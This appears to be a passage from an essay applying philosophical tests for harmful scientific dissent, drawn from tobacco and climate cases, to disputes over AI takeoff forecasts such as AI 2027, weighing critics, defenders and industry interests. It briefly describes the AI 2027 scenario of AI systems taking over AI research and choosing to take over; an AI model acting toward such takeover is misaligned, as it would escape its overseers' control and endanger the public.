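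3. **Skewed risks.** "The dissenting research involves intolerance for producer risks at the expense of public risks." In other words, the research protects the makers from false alarms by exposing everyone else to missed dangers.
4. **Separate victims.** "Producer risks and public risks fall largely upon different parties." The people who gain from the skew don't have to live with its results.

Three of these conditions concern practical harm, so it isn't obvious why they should identify harm to *knowledge*. Biddle and Leuschner argue that physicists can ignore shoddy research attacking Einstein's theory of simultaneity because no powerful group would profit from its success. But think tanks, newspapers and politicians support shoddy research that would save an industry money, and scientists have to keep answering it. The harm therefore depends on how a society spreads and uses research.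 Biddle and Leuschner accept that in a differently organised society, dissent that met all four conditions might do no damage.

### The hockey stick as a test case

Their main climate example is McIntyre and McKitrick's criticism of the hockey stick. Wrongly rejecting human-caused warming would do severe harm, mostly to people in developing countries and future generations, while needless emission limits would cost fossil-fuel companies most. Politicians also used the criticism. Senator James Inhofe cited the pair's first paper when he opposed a 2003 bill to limit emissions. In 2005 Congressman Joe Barton wrote to Mann and other scientists demanding detailed records.

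The condition on broken standards fits much less well. Biddle and Leuschner say that McIntyre and McKitrick discarded a warming pattern as noise, a charge they take largely from Mann's own book. But the two critics had kept as many patterns as Mann's team. Biddle and Leuschner also say that the National Research Council committee vindicated Mann's team, but they don't mention that it found the centring method biased. They have a better case against McIntyre and McKitrick's 2003 paper, which they say used an incorrect version of the data.

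The example shows how easily someone applying the account can condemn a correct technical point because of who else uses it. Inhofe and Barton could misuse a valid criticism as easily as a bad one.

### What attacks do to scientists

Barton asked Mann for his funding sources, his computer code and a detailed account of his work for the IPCC. He implied that he could force Mann to answer, though he couldn't. Mann still had to get legal advice and write a reply, which took time he would rather have spent on research and teaching. Biddle and Leuschner think such demands harm science directly, but they worry even more that other researchers who see them will become timid.

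Some evidence suggests that contrarian attacks have made climate scientists timid. Several studies found that IPCC reports had underestimated emissions and sea-level rise. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues proposed in 2012 that scientists may have understated their results partly because they feared contrarians would call them alarmists. Oreskes and Conway report that one scientist preferred conservative estimates because they made her feel more "secure". Cook (2020) writes that attacks influence how climate scientists report results, but that scientists already lean towards avoiding false alarms. That tendency alone could explain the underestimates. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing topics that contrarians targeted with similar topics they left alone.

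Leuschner returned to the question in *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?* (2018), which presents further evidence that climate scepticism harms research. She concludes that someone has to expose manufactured dissent to protect science and public debate, even though honest critics may be targeted too.

In *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* (2017), Biddle, Ian James Kidd and Leuschner go further and argue that such criticism can corrupt the people subjected to it by creating conditions in which they develop intellectual vices. Dogmatism is an obvious candidate, because a researcher who knows that opponents will broadcast any admission of error has a reason to stop admitting errors. If this is right, a defender's evasiveness may result from earlier attacks, but readers should trust an evasive defender less whatever the cause.

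### Objections to testing for bad dissent

De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that all the usual criteria for spotting inappropriate dissent are flawed. Bad faith is the most popular criterion, and de Melo-Martín's later paper explains why it fails. Nobody can see into a critic's mind, a research project may involve dozens of people with different motives, and others can use the results for their own purposes. Proof of bad faith also tends to come too late. The tobacco industry's research committee was already forty years old when the medical journal *JAMA* published studies of the industry's internal documents. *The Cigarette Papers* relates how 4,000 pages of such documents from Brown & Williamson reached Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, in May 1994. In *JAMA*, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) called such papers "our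 first look at the inner workings" of the industry in a crucial period. A companion article, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), examined how the companies' lawyers had helped to choose scientific projects.

Financial interests are easier to discover but no more reliable as a test. As Furman points out in a review of the book, Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry. Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, had investments in alternative energy. A rule that excluded everyone with a financial stake would exclude both of them.

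The test of whether someone has broken a standard is no simpler to apply, because the two sides often disagree about the answer. One group may see signal where another sees noise, which is roughly what happened in the dispute over the "hockey stick" temperature graph.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also object to the conditions about producers. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, work against the interests of drug companies, so their dissent doesn't protect producers at the public's expense. It has still done great damage. After President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa came to distrust mainstream AIDS science and consulted dissenters, about 330,000 people died avoidably. Even in climate policy, some producers, such as makers of wind turbines, gain when people accept that climate change is dangerous.

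A mistaken test also hurts honest critics. Suppose that ten of a hundred critics are manufacturing doubt, and that a test catches eight of them but also flags a fifth of the honest ones. It flags 26 people, of whom 18 are honest. Those 18 lose little if readers only check the flagged critics more carefully, but if journals refuse to publish everyone flagged, more than two-thirds of the people they ban will be honest. De Melo-Martín adds that the damage would probably fall hardest on outsiders who challenge accepted methods, since scientific communities tend to be conservative about methods.

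She would rather put the effort into making scientific institutions trustworthy and arguing openly about values. Many people accept that humans are warming the planet but still oppose a given climate policy because they worry about its cost or fairness. More evidence about warming won't settle that disagreement.

### Miller's repair

Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, accepts the objection about producers but thinks that a better test is possible. He calls dissent inappropriate if it fails *any one* of three requirements:

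- **Political legitimacy.** The process that produced the dissenting view, and that turned it into policy if anyone did, has to be legitimate. Massive lobbying would count against it, for example.
- **Fairness.** The risks of accepting the dissent have to fall fairly on the different groups in society.
- **Workable thresholds.** The standard of evidence has to let researchers tell real effects from chance, and the researchers mustn't knowingly set it so that one result is very unlikely to appear.

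The last requirement deals well with disputed standards. Scientists can reasonably disagree about whether a significance level should be 5% or 7%, but nobody can learn much at 45%. Miller also describes an experiment in which almost all the ladybirds that ate corn with a built-in poison against root worms had died after eight days. In a follow-up, the industry's researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybirds. A reader can see the flaw in the follow-up without knowing the researcher's motives.

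Fairness is a weaker test of knowledge. Whether a forecast of dangerous AI in ten years is right does not depend on who would suffer if it were wrong. Miller replies that researchers make value judgements throughout their work, so a claim that depends on unjust ones is flawed as knowledge. That is plausible when the values influence how researchers set up a study, as with the rats, but much less plausible when a critic has found an arithmetical error whose correction happens to suit a powerful company.

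The two sides may also disagree about which policy is risky. HIV deniers say the drugs cause the illness, so each side accuses the other of endangering patients. Miller recommends going with the view more likely to rest on knowledge. A consensus probably rests on knowledge if its members use the same terms in the same sense, draw on several independent kinds of evidence, and come from varied backgrounds. The medical consensus on HIV arguably meets these conditions.

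### Trying the conditions on AI forecasts

Before applying these tests to AI, a reader has to decide which claim H stands for. A great deal of evidence supports the claim that AI systems can do longer software tasks than they could in 2023. The claim that a superhuman coder will arrive by 2029 has much less support, and attacking it doesn't mean denying the first claim.

If H is the claim that a fast and dangerous takeoff could come soon, wrongly rejecting it could plausibly have severe consequences, because people would be unprepared. But the condition ignores how likely H is. The more frightening a forecast is, the more easily its critics meet the condition, even if the forecaster has no evidence. The condition also ignores the harm of wrongly accepting H. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI would probably increase the danger, so here too the two sides disagree about which mistake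 is worse.

AI forecasting has few established standards. Forecasters broadly agree that they should publish their code, state their uncertainty and correct their bugs. But they have no equivalent of the toxicologists' rule about rats, and they don't agree on whether a model must reproduce the past before anyone relies on it. In the dispute over *AI 2027*, the critic asked for the stricter practice.

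AI takeoff also has no settled finding to dissent from. Harker (2015) reserves the term "created scientific controversy" for cases where experts broadly agree but the public believes they are deeply divided. AI experts are divided, as the spread of their extinction estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament showed. Their views on takeoff don't pass Miller's three checks either. Company leaders use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, and the methods that gave the AI Futures Project similar dates in August 2026 all belong to one model. Because the division is real, a critic can't create a false impression of it, though he could exaggerate disagreement on narrower points where the evidence is good.

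Biddle and Leuschner say in a footnote that by climate sceptics they don't mean scientists who merely doubt that models are valid or useful. By the same rule, their account doesn't cover someone who says only that a timeline model is badly built.

The division of risks is partly there:

| Hypothesis | Who loses most if people wrongly accept it | Who loses most if people wrongly reject it |
|---|---|---|
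| Smoking causes cancer | Cigarette makers | Smokers and people near them |
| Emissions are warming the planet | Industries with high emissions | People in developing countries and future generations |
| A dangerous AI takeoff may be near | AI companies, and people who would have benefited from faster progress | The public, and in the worst cases the companies' own staff |

An AI company that demanded certainty before it would accept any safety rule would be avoiding producer risk by putting the public at risk, much as the tobacco companies did. But forecasts of rapid progress can help an AI company attract investors and customers, so criticising such a forecast may cost the company money. Tobacco firms had no comparable use for the claim that their product was powerful and dangerous. The people who profit from AI also overlap more with its potential victims than in the tobacco case, since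 a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill shareholders too, though a smaller one might not affect them.

So most criticism of AI takeoff models doesn't meet all four conditions, but that doesn't show the criticism is good. Biddle and Leuschner offer conditions that are sufficient for harm, and say explicitly that they aren't trying to list necessary ones. HIV denial doesn't meet all four, yet it caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. A critic of AI forecasts can fall outside the test and still be careless, dishonest or wrong. The test also covers only dissent, so it doesn't apply to a company that promotes a confident forecast to manufacture agreement, as the opioid makers did with pain treatment.

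### Questions about conduct

Readers can do better by looking at what a critic does in public. De Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that rules of conduct can reliably separate good research from bad, and a skilled propagandist could learn to follow them. But the rules can still help readers decide whom to check more carefully, and honest critics can follow them with little effort. Readers can use them while the dispute is still going on and apply them equally to people defending a forecast.

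**Does the critic say what would change their mind?** Panzer's industry could call for research indefinitely because it never had to say which result would be enough. A useful answer includes a measurement, a value and a date. A critic who expects slow progress might say they would reconsider if AI agents could complete half of a fixed set of month-long projects by the end of 2028. Someone who has only reported a bug might only need to say how far the corrected forecast would have to move for the bug to matter. A forecaster should also be able to name the result that would push their own date back.

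**Do they hold both sides to one standard?** In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor says that the companies spent decades trying to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, then told courts that everyone had always known smoking was bad for them, so smokers had only themselves to blame. An AI critic who dismisses METR's tasks as artificial when models pass them shouldn't cite the same tasks when models fail, and a forecaster who says that a poor backcast proves little shouldn't advertise a good one.

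**Do they retract errors?** The anti-smoking group ASH complained in *Trust Us* that nobody in the tobacco industry had withdrawn any of its earlier false statements. ASH campaigns against the industry, but anyone could disprove the charge by producing a retraction. A missing retraction means little if nobody has found a mistake, and a company facing lawsuits may keep quiet on its lawyers' advice. A critic who has seen a correction, hasn't answered it, and keeps repeating the claim to new audiences is a much worse sign. Readers can check for this by comparing the date of the correction with the dates of later claims.

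## Judging the critics and defenders of AI takeoff models

People arguing about AI seldom ask critics what would change their minds before calling them deniers. The word came into the debate from the fights over tobacco and climate, and people on every side now draw on those fights to attack their opponents. Some compare AI sceptics to climate deniers, while others insult people who warn about AI by comparing them to people who warn about the climate.

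### The charge of denial

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) compares AI risk denial with climate denial in detail. He adapts a definition of climate denial to define "AI risk denial" as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He writes that climate denial dangerously delayed government action and that denial of AI risk could do the same, so people should call it out. He reserves the word "denier" for someone who denies that existing AI systems pose any risk, and calls someone who doubts the danger of future superintelligent AI a sceptic, because such systems don't exist and nobody can test them. Takeoff models are about those future systems, so by his definitions most of their critics aren't deniers.

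The consensus Yampolskiy cites is also weaker than the one on climate. He points to open letters with thousands of signatures and industry coalitions with similar aims. He discounts the opinions of most AI researchers because he thinks knowing how to build AI doesn't make anyone an expert on its safety. The remaining consensus is largely among people who entered the field because they were worried. In 2009 a panel of AI researchers considered whether AI might set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing its own successors, and was sceptical overall. Yampolskiy quotes the panel as an example of the attitude he wants to overcome.

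He lists "we will have time to prepare" among the objections that need an answer. He sensibly answers that nobody knows how fast takeoff will be and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst. But in the same paragraph he calls a fast takeoff likely without giving a reason. A critic who asked for one wouldn't be denying any finding.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, had raised a different worry in 2018. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose. His main example of politicised scepticism was the tobacco industry's campaign. When he looked for anything similar among those who doubted that superintelligence was possible or dangerous, he found only hints. Nobody was running advertising campaigns, and much of the argument took place in journals. The AI researcher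 Oren Etzioni published a quotation comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but then apologised.

Some of the hints of politicised scepticism that Baum found came from academics who feared that another round of broken promises would cost AI research its funding, as had happened in Britain after a critical report in 1973. Others came from company leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg, and from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom some observers had likened to climate sceptics. Baum had no document showing any of their motives. He expected more politicised scepticism if advanced AI became profitable, because the companies developing it could afford a campaign as large as the tobacco industry's. A survey had found 45 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence, only two of which dismissed the risks. He warned that this might not last, since ExxonMobil's publicity had cast doubt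 on climate findings that its own scientists had confirmed.

Companies have since staked enormous sums on advanced AI, so Baum's condition has largely been met. It is harder to say whether his prediction has come true, because his definition depends on motives that outsiders can't see.

More recently Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, argued in "The rise of AI denialism", published in the online magazine Big Think, that AI agents will soon be part of everything people do, and that those who call AI just another tech boom are making it harder to prepare. According to Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, he explains the denial as a stage of grief, caused by fear of losing "cognitive supremacy" to machines.

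The linguist Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, replied that the label is an attempt to dismiss critics out of hand, and that Rosenberg argues with unnamed "pundits" and "influencers". She is right about the unnamed sources, because nobody can look up what they said. Mind Matters adds that Rosenberg shifts from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, a psychological reaction. Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design as an alternative to evolution, so its writers have their own reasons to dislike the word "denialist". Their objection is still correct, because although grief might explain why somebody believes something false, Rosenberg first has to show that it's false.

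The label fits better when the claim is about what AI can do now. Mounk applies it in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* to articles that portray chatbots as incapable of basic tasks. Anyone can check such a claim by giving a chatbot the task. A journalist who keeps repeating the claim after it stops being true is ignoring evidence, much as Rosenberg says. Even then, telling readers that the journalist's example is two years old would be more useful than labeling the journalist's attitude.

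Bender says that AI's promise is mostly hype, but unless she names a test that would show otherwise, readers can't find out if she is wrong. When the business professor Ethan Mollick asked critics to help test AI as stringently as possible, she refused, saying that it isn't her job to set up test cases for technology companies. She is free to work on other things, and her objections to data centres and the treatment of workers don't depend on how capable AI is.

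### The same comparison in reverse

Commentators who reject climate warnings have drawn the opposite lesson. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* calls AI alarm a near copy of the climate "template", in which campaigners predict disaster, demand sweeping government powers, and set a new date when the old one passes. Its evidence includes the people and institutions involved in both debates. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, now lists AI alongside climate change.

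The overlap shows that people who worry about one global danger often worry about another, but not that either worry is mistaken. The Dossier also lists failed climate prophecies, such as drowned cities and ice-free Arctics, without naming a single climate model. Most published projections of global temperature held up. If AI forecasts really resembled those projections, people should trust them more than they do now.

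The article is better when it checks claims against evidence than when it makes comparisons. A US Senate committee report released by Bernie Sanders warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The Dossier responds with research from the Yale Budget Lab, which found no major disruption in the labour market, and from Anthropic, which found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. These findings are a fair answer to anyone who says mass unemployment has already begun, but they don't refute a forecast about the next ten years. The Dossier also calls the alarmists' predictions unfalsifiable and, a paragraph later, says that data already contradict them, but the same prediction can't be both unfalsifiable and contradicted by data.

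### Who gains from doubt, and who gains from belief

Oil companies had a simple interest in the climate debate. Doubt about climate models delayed limits on their product, and belief in the models didn't help them sell any more oil. AI companies have interests that pull both ways:

| What people come to believe | How an AI company could gain | How it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon be extremely capable | Investors, customers and government contracts | Governments take an interest in regulating it |
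| AI could cause a catastrophe | Less attention to present harms; rules that small rivals can't afford | Strict safety laws, or a halt to its work |
| Dangerous AI is a long way off | Regulation comes later | Investors see less reason for its high valuation |

A cynic can therefore attribute almost anything an AI company says to self-interest. That accusation helps a reader only if it comes with evidence of what the company did.

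Researchers at four universities searched 100 news stories for evidence of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to serve companies instead of people. The stories appeared around the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, all between 2023 and 2025. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the researchers identified 27 patterns of capture and found 249 cases in the stories. Among the most common was "narrative capture", typically the claim that regulation stifles innovation or is just red tape. Companies also often broke laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour, or interpreted them in contentious ways. The summary also mentions lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers, officials who go on to work for AI companies, and large donations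 to political parties.

The study supports the claim that AI companies use methods familiar from tobacco and oil. It doesn't measure how well the methods work, and the researchers say they can't show that attempts at capture cause citizens to lose influence. Journalists write about conduct that seems newsworthy, so we can't tell from 249 cases in 100 stories how often companies behave this way. The usual argument in those stories was that rules cost too much, whereas the tobacco industry argued that nobody had proved the danger. A company can complain about red tape while agreeing with everything in *AI 2027*. Political donations can also buy opposition to a law without anyone disputing a forecast.

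Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, a news digest from one week in August 2025, describes two examples of lobbying. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, urged California's governor to oppose five AI bills, including SB 53. OpenAI wrote to him suggesting that the state treat the company as complying with state law because it had signed agreements including a European code of practice. As Transformer describes them, neither example involves criticism of a timeline or takeoff model.

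In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy. AI executives talk about future catastrophes so that politicians forget present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, he argues, whereas cigarette makers asked for more research into a present harm. He notes that several executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none kept to it. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

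The order of these events fits his theory, but he doesn't show that the warnings caused the weakening. He has no documents like the tobacco memos, and he thinks the executives more likely stumbled on a useful story than agreed on one in secret. SB 53 is also hard for his theory to explain. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an excerpt from the newsletter author's report for *MIT Technology Review*, calls it the first major American AI safety bill, and people who warn of catastrophe counted its passage as progress. The technology industry's trade group fought the bill, which it would have had little reason to do if their warnings mainly protected the industry from regulation.

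The broken moratorium suggests that a company calling for a slowdown can be judged by what it gives up. It gives something up if it stops its own training runs or backs a binding law that will cost it money, but not if it signs a letter and carries on as before.

Others make similar accusations. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* holds that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous to block free open-source projects that compete with them. The motive is plausible, because a safety rule that costs ten million dollars a year to comply with would barely affect a giant company but would close a volunteer project. But a rule can favour large companies and still be necessary. Few people would abolish large drug trials because only rich companies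 can afford them.

In November 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was advising the White House on AI, accused AI's critics of manufacturing public opinion, as the tobacco industry had been accused of doing. He said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used over a billion dollars from a few rich donors to make the public distrust AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has traced the funding of hundreds of groups. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

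The funding is real, and Weiss-Blatt's map gives readers a reason to check the work of groups that share a donor. The poll doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind, since China and the United States differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the donors' movement, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires discuss. If so, the billionaires' campaign can't explain much of the distrust. Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt calls by far the largest donor, also pays for safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is evidence against seeing it as an enemy of the industry. Sacks had interests of his own, since his firm invests in technology, although it moved to sell its stakes in Meta and Musk's company xAI when he became an adviser.

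### titotal's critique and its title

titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model passes nearly every question about conduct. His objections named equations and pieces of code. He stuck to one part of the project, had Lifland check the draft for errors, published the code for his graphs and told readers to be sceptical of blog posts, including his own. He asked them to give the authors time to respond, and linked to the response when it came. Both sides corrected mistakes. He drew no conclusion about regulation at all.

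Zvi calls the substance of titotal's critique excellent but objects to its presentation. The title calls the models "bad", there are jabs throughout, and he thinks people who read only the opening and the conclusion get "vibes". He quotes a defence by the AI researcher Neel Nanda, who says that many people read only titles, and that titotal wanted to tell a wide audience that these models didn't deserve their prestige. Zvi replies that he would hope for a better goal than lowering somebody's status.

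Nanda has the better argument here. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks, by its authors' account. titotal had been content to ignore it and wait for the predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, and he suspected this was partly because it looked rigorous. So it is fair to ask whether it was rigorous, and any honest answer will affect its status. titotal's title also states what his article argues. Zvi's complaint would be much stronger if the title had claimed something the article never tried to show, such as that AI progress is slow.

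Zvi also lists titotal's other posts, most of them sceptical about AI or about the people who worry about it. He says he isn't accusing titotal of having an axe to grind, "but it is what it is", which still hints at the accusation. The list might help a reader guess which arguments titotal would leave out, but it has no bearing on whether his algebra is correct.

The economist Tyler Cowen read more into the critique than it contained. He shared it under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles" and said that it vindicated his view that "AI doom talk" needs formal modelling and traditional peer review. But titotal had found the errors in a formal model, and that model forecast when an AI coder would arrive rather than when doom would. Zvi replies that titotal's post was the peer review, and that the system worked. It did find the errors within about ten weeks, without a journal, whereas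 the journal that published the Douglass test on tropical warming missed a fatal one. Still, Zvi's system has a gap that he seems to accept. If a forecast has to go viral before anyone reviews it, its audience will have read it before the errors are found. One reviewer asking for a backcast in March 2025 could have done more good than titotal did in June.

### Marcus and Naam

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, criticizes the story but not most of the code. Some of his criticisms are specific and correct. He points out that the appendix supports only the claim that superhuman coding *could* arrive in 2027, while the story also depends on machines developing their own drives and choosing to take over. He also complains that the scenario introduces a series of ever better AI systems without explaining how anyone would build them.

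His best-known sort of argument, multiplying the odds, is much weaker. Suppose, he says, that the story needs eight things to happen, each with a 5% chance and each independent of the others. The chance of all eight is

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

or about four in a hundred billion, and Marcus concludes that an asteroid is far likelier to hit him. He calls the 5% generous but gives no reason for choosing it. At 50% each, the answer is 0.4%, which is a hundred million times larger.

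Independence matters as well. If AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of the eight steps has a 90% chance if it's fast and a 10% chance if it's slow, then each step still has a 50% chance on its own. But the chance of all eight is about 22%, because they tend to happen together. Marcus says he assumes independence "for simplicity", and in this example that assumption makes the answer more than fifty times smaller. The calculation also covers only one exact story, and any detailed story about the future is unlikely. Marcus himself writes that a missed step would move the timeline back, which is very different from the outcome never happening.

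He deserves credit for making predictions that people can check. He expected AI research agents to stay in a "just a demo" phase for years. By October 2026 OpenAI's agents had left that phase and were finishing almost half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, though the tasks they didn't finish alone fit his complaint about reliability. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), Marcus reprinted a list of objections from a draft of the previous summer. In one, he saw no evidence that AI could compete with human technologists except in menial work "like autocomplete for coding". In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take people about 12 hours. Marcus was honest about the list's date but didn't say which objections no longer held.

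Marcus's policy conclusions set him apart from people who attack climate models to stop regulation. He wants legislation on AI and an international research effort on safety, and he says that even ten or twenty years isn't a long time to prepare. He objects to *AI 2027* partly because he thinks it backfires. In his view, stories about imminent AGI are free marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic and encourage a race with China. In the 2026 essay he suggests they also helped make the US government covet the technology. This could all be true, but he doesn't identify an investor or official who acted because of a warning rather than the companies' own sales pitch.

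Naam's objection, that AI does far less in practice than *AI 2027* and METR's chart suggest, is easier to test because he uses data from the companies, and each new release can support or contradict his claim. His claim about the present gap is well supported, but he overstates the case for slow progress. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is evidence against a general slowdown, but it concerns well-defined tasks, so he could still be right about messier work. The gap is also not an argument for any particular policy. If the gap is real, governments have more time, which they may or may not use to prepare.

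### What a disappointing release can prove

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after an enormous build-up. The launch went badly, with technical faults and an unpopular decision to withdraw older models. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written confidently about building AGI. Goldman (2025) reports in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that by late August he was saying the term wasn't useful.

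That weekend Sacks said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea that AGI was imminent had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks's full post was better than its slogan. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) summarises his claims that the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and people still had to give AI its goals and check its output. Those claims were mostly fair in August 2025. A close race is also some evidence against one company suddenly leaving all the others behind. But *AI 2027* had AI taking over AI research in 2027, which nothing that happened in August 2025 could rule out.

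Replies came quickly, and many included numbers. Transformer noted that GPT-5 was on METR's exponential trend, and that nobody should have expected a leap from a model that wasn't much bigger. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* compared GPT-5, which solved 65% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-4 Turbo, which had solved 2.8% in late 2023. According to Zvi's *GPT-5*, Dean Ball, who had just left a White House job, said that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The commentator Prinz, quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, blamed the name, because OpenAI had called a cheap, fast model "GPT-5" when it had stronger ones.

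GPT-5 was still some evidence for longer timelines. Most of the people whom *MIT Technology Review*'s reporter interviewed about AI safety said that their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. A made-up example shows how much a single release should change a forecast. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive by the end of 2027, and thinks a release as modest as GPT-5 is twice as likely if the coder won't arrive by then. Their estimate should fall to 11%. For it to fall to 1%, the modest release would have to be about 25 times as likely if the coder won't arrive by then. A claim of "proven wrong" needs evidence about that strong, and neither adviser's post offered it.

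Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has warned about AI for years, told the magazine that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". That is true of his case, but *AI 2027* has a year in its title, and critics are entitled to judge it by that date once the year is over.

According to Obsolete, neither Sacks nor Krishnan responded to requests for comment. Kokotajlo called their posts "deranged and/or dishonest", which gave them no argument to answer. By November, Sacks had shifted from discussing AI's capabilities to discussing who funded the people worried about it.

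Roytburg describes him as a long-standing supporter of an industry-friendly approach without regulation. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* complains that officials, when pressed, rule out AGI only in the very near future, yet make policy as if it were decades away. Officials with influence over the rules were thus treating a doubtful forecast as a small risk. Of the cases in this debate, this one comes closest to the climate pattern, but it lacks anything like the emails from the Energy Department's climate group. The posts alone can't show that Sacks or Krishnan doubted what they wrote, or that a company had asked for it.

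### The same questions for defenders

The AI Futures Project does about as well as titotal on answering critics and correcting errors. It published its code, paid people who found mistakes and moved its dates. Its worst failing came earlier, in how it presented the model. titotal says *AI 2027* was presented to readers as a forecast based on rigorous modelling, with "detailed research" in five appendices and hundreds of reviewers, some of whom had seen only parts of it. Marcus says it was written like a thriller but made to look like science. The authors never claimed that 2027 was their median, but readers had to go to an appendix to find the medians.

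The notice that AI 2027 relied on intuitive judgment came eight months after publication. By then the story had reached the US government, and Vice President J.D. Vance claimed to have read it. The committee that reviewed the hockey stick graph had made a similar complaint about Mann's team. It mostly upheld their curve but not their claims about certainty. In both cases, a one-sentence caveat beside the graph would have fixed the problem.

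Defenders who answer with the word "denial" do worse on every question. Rosenberg named no critic, so nobody could reply on the critic's behalf or ask Rosenberg for a correction. Yampolskiy also uses the label, but he answers the objections. For example, he replies to people who say superintelligence is too far off to worry about by arguing that making it safe might take even longer. That is a real argument, and calling the other side deniers adds nothing to it.

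Transformer, by contrast, answered Sacks by citing METR's trend, and further down the same page it reported new METR research that weakened the trend as a guide to real work. The research found that AI agents often wrote code that worked but needed fixing before anyone could use it.
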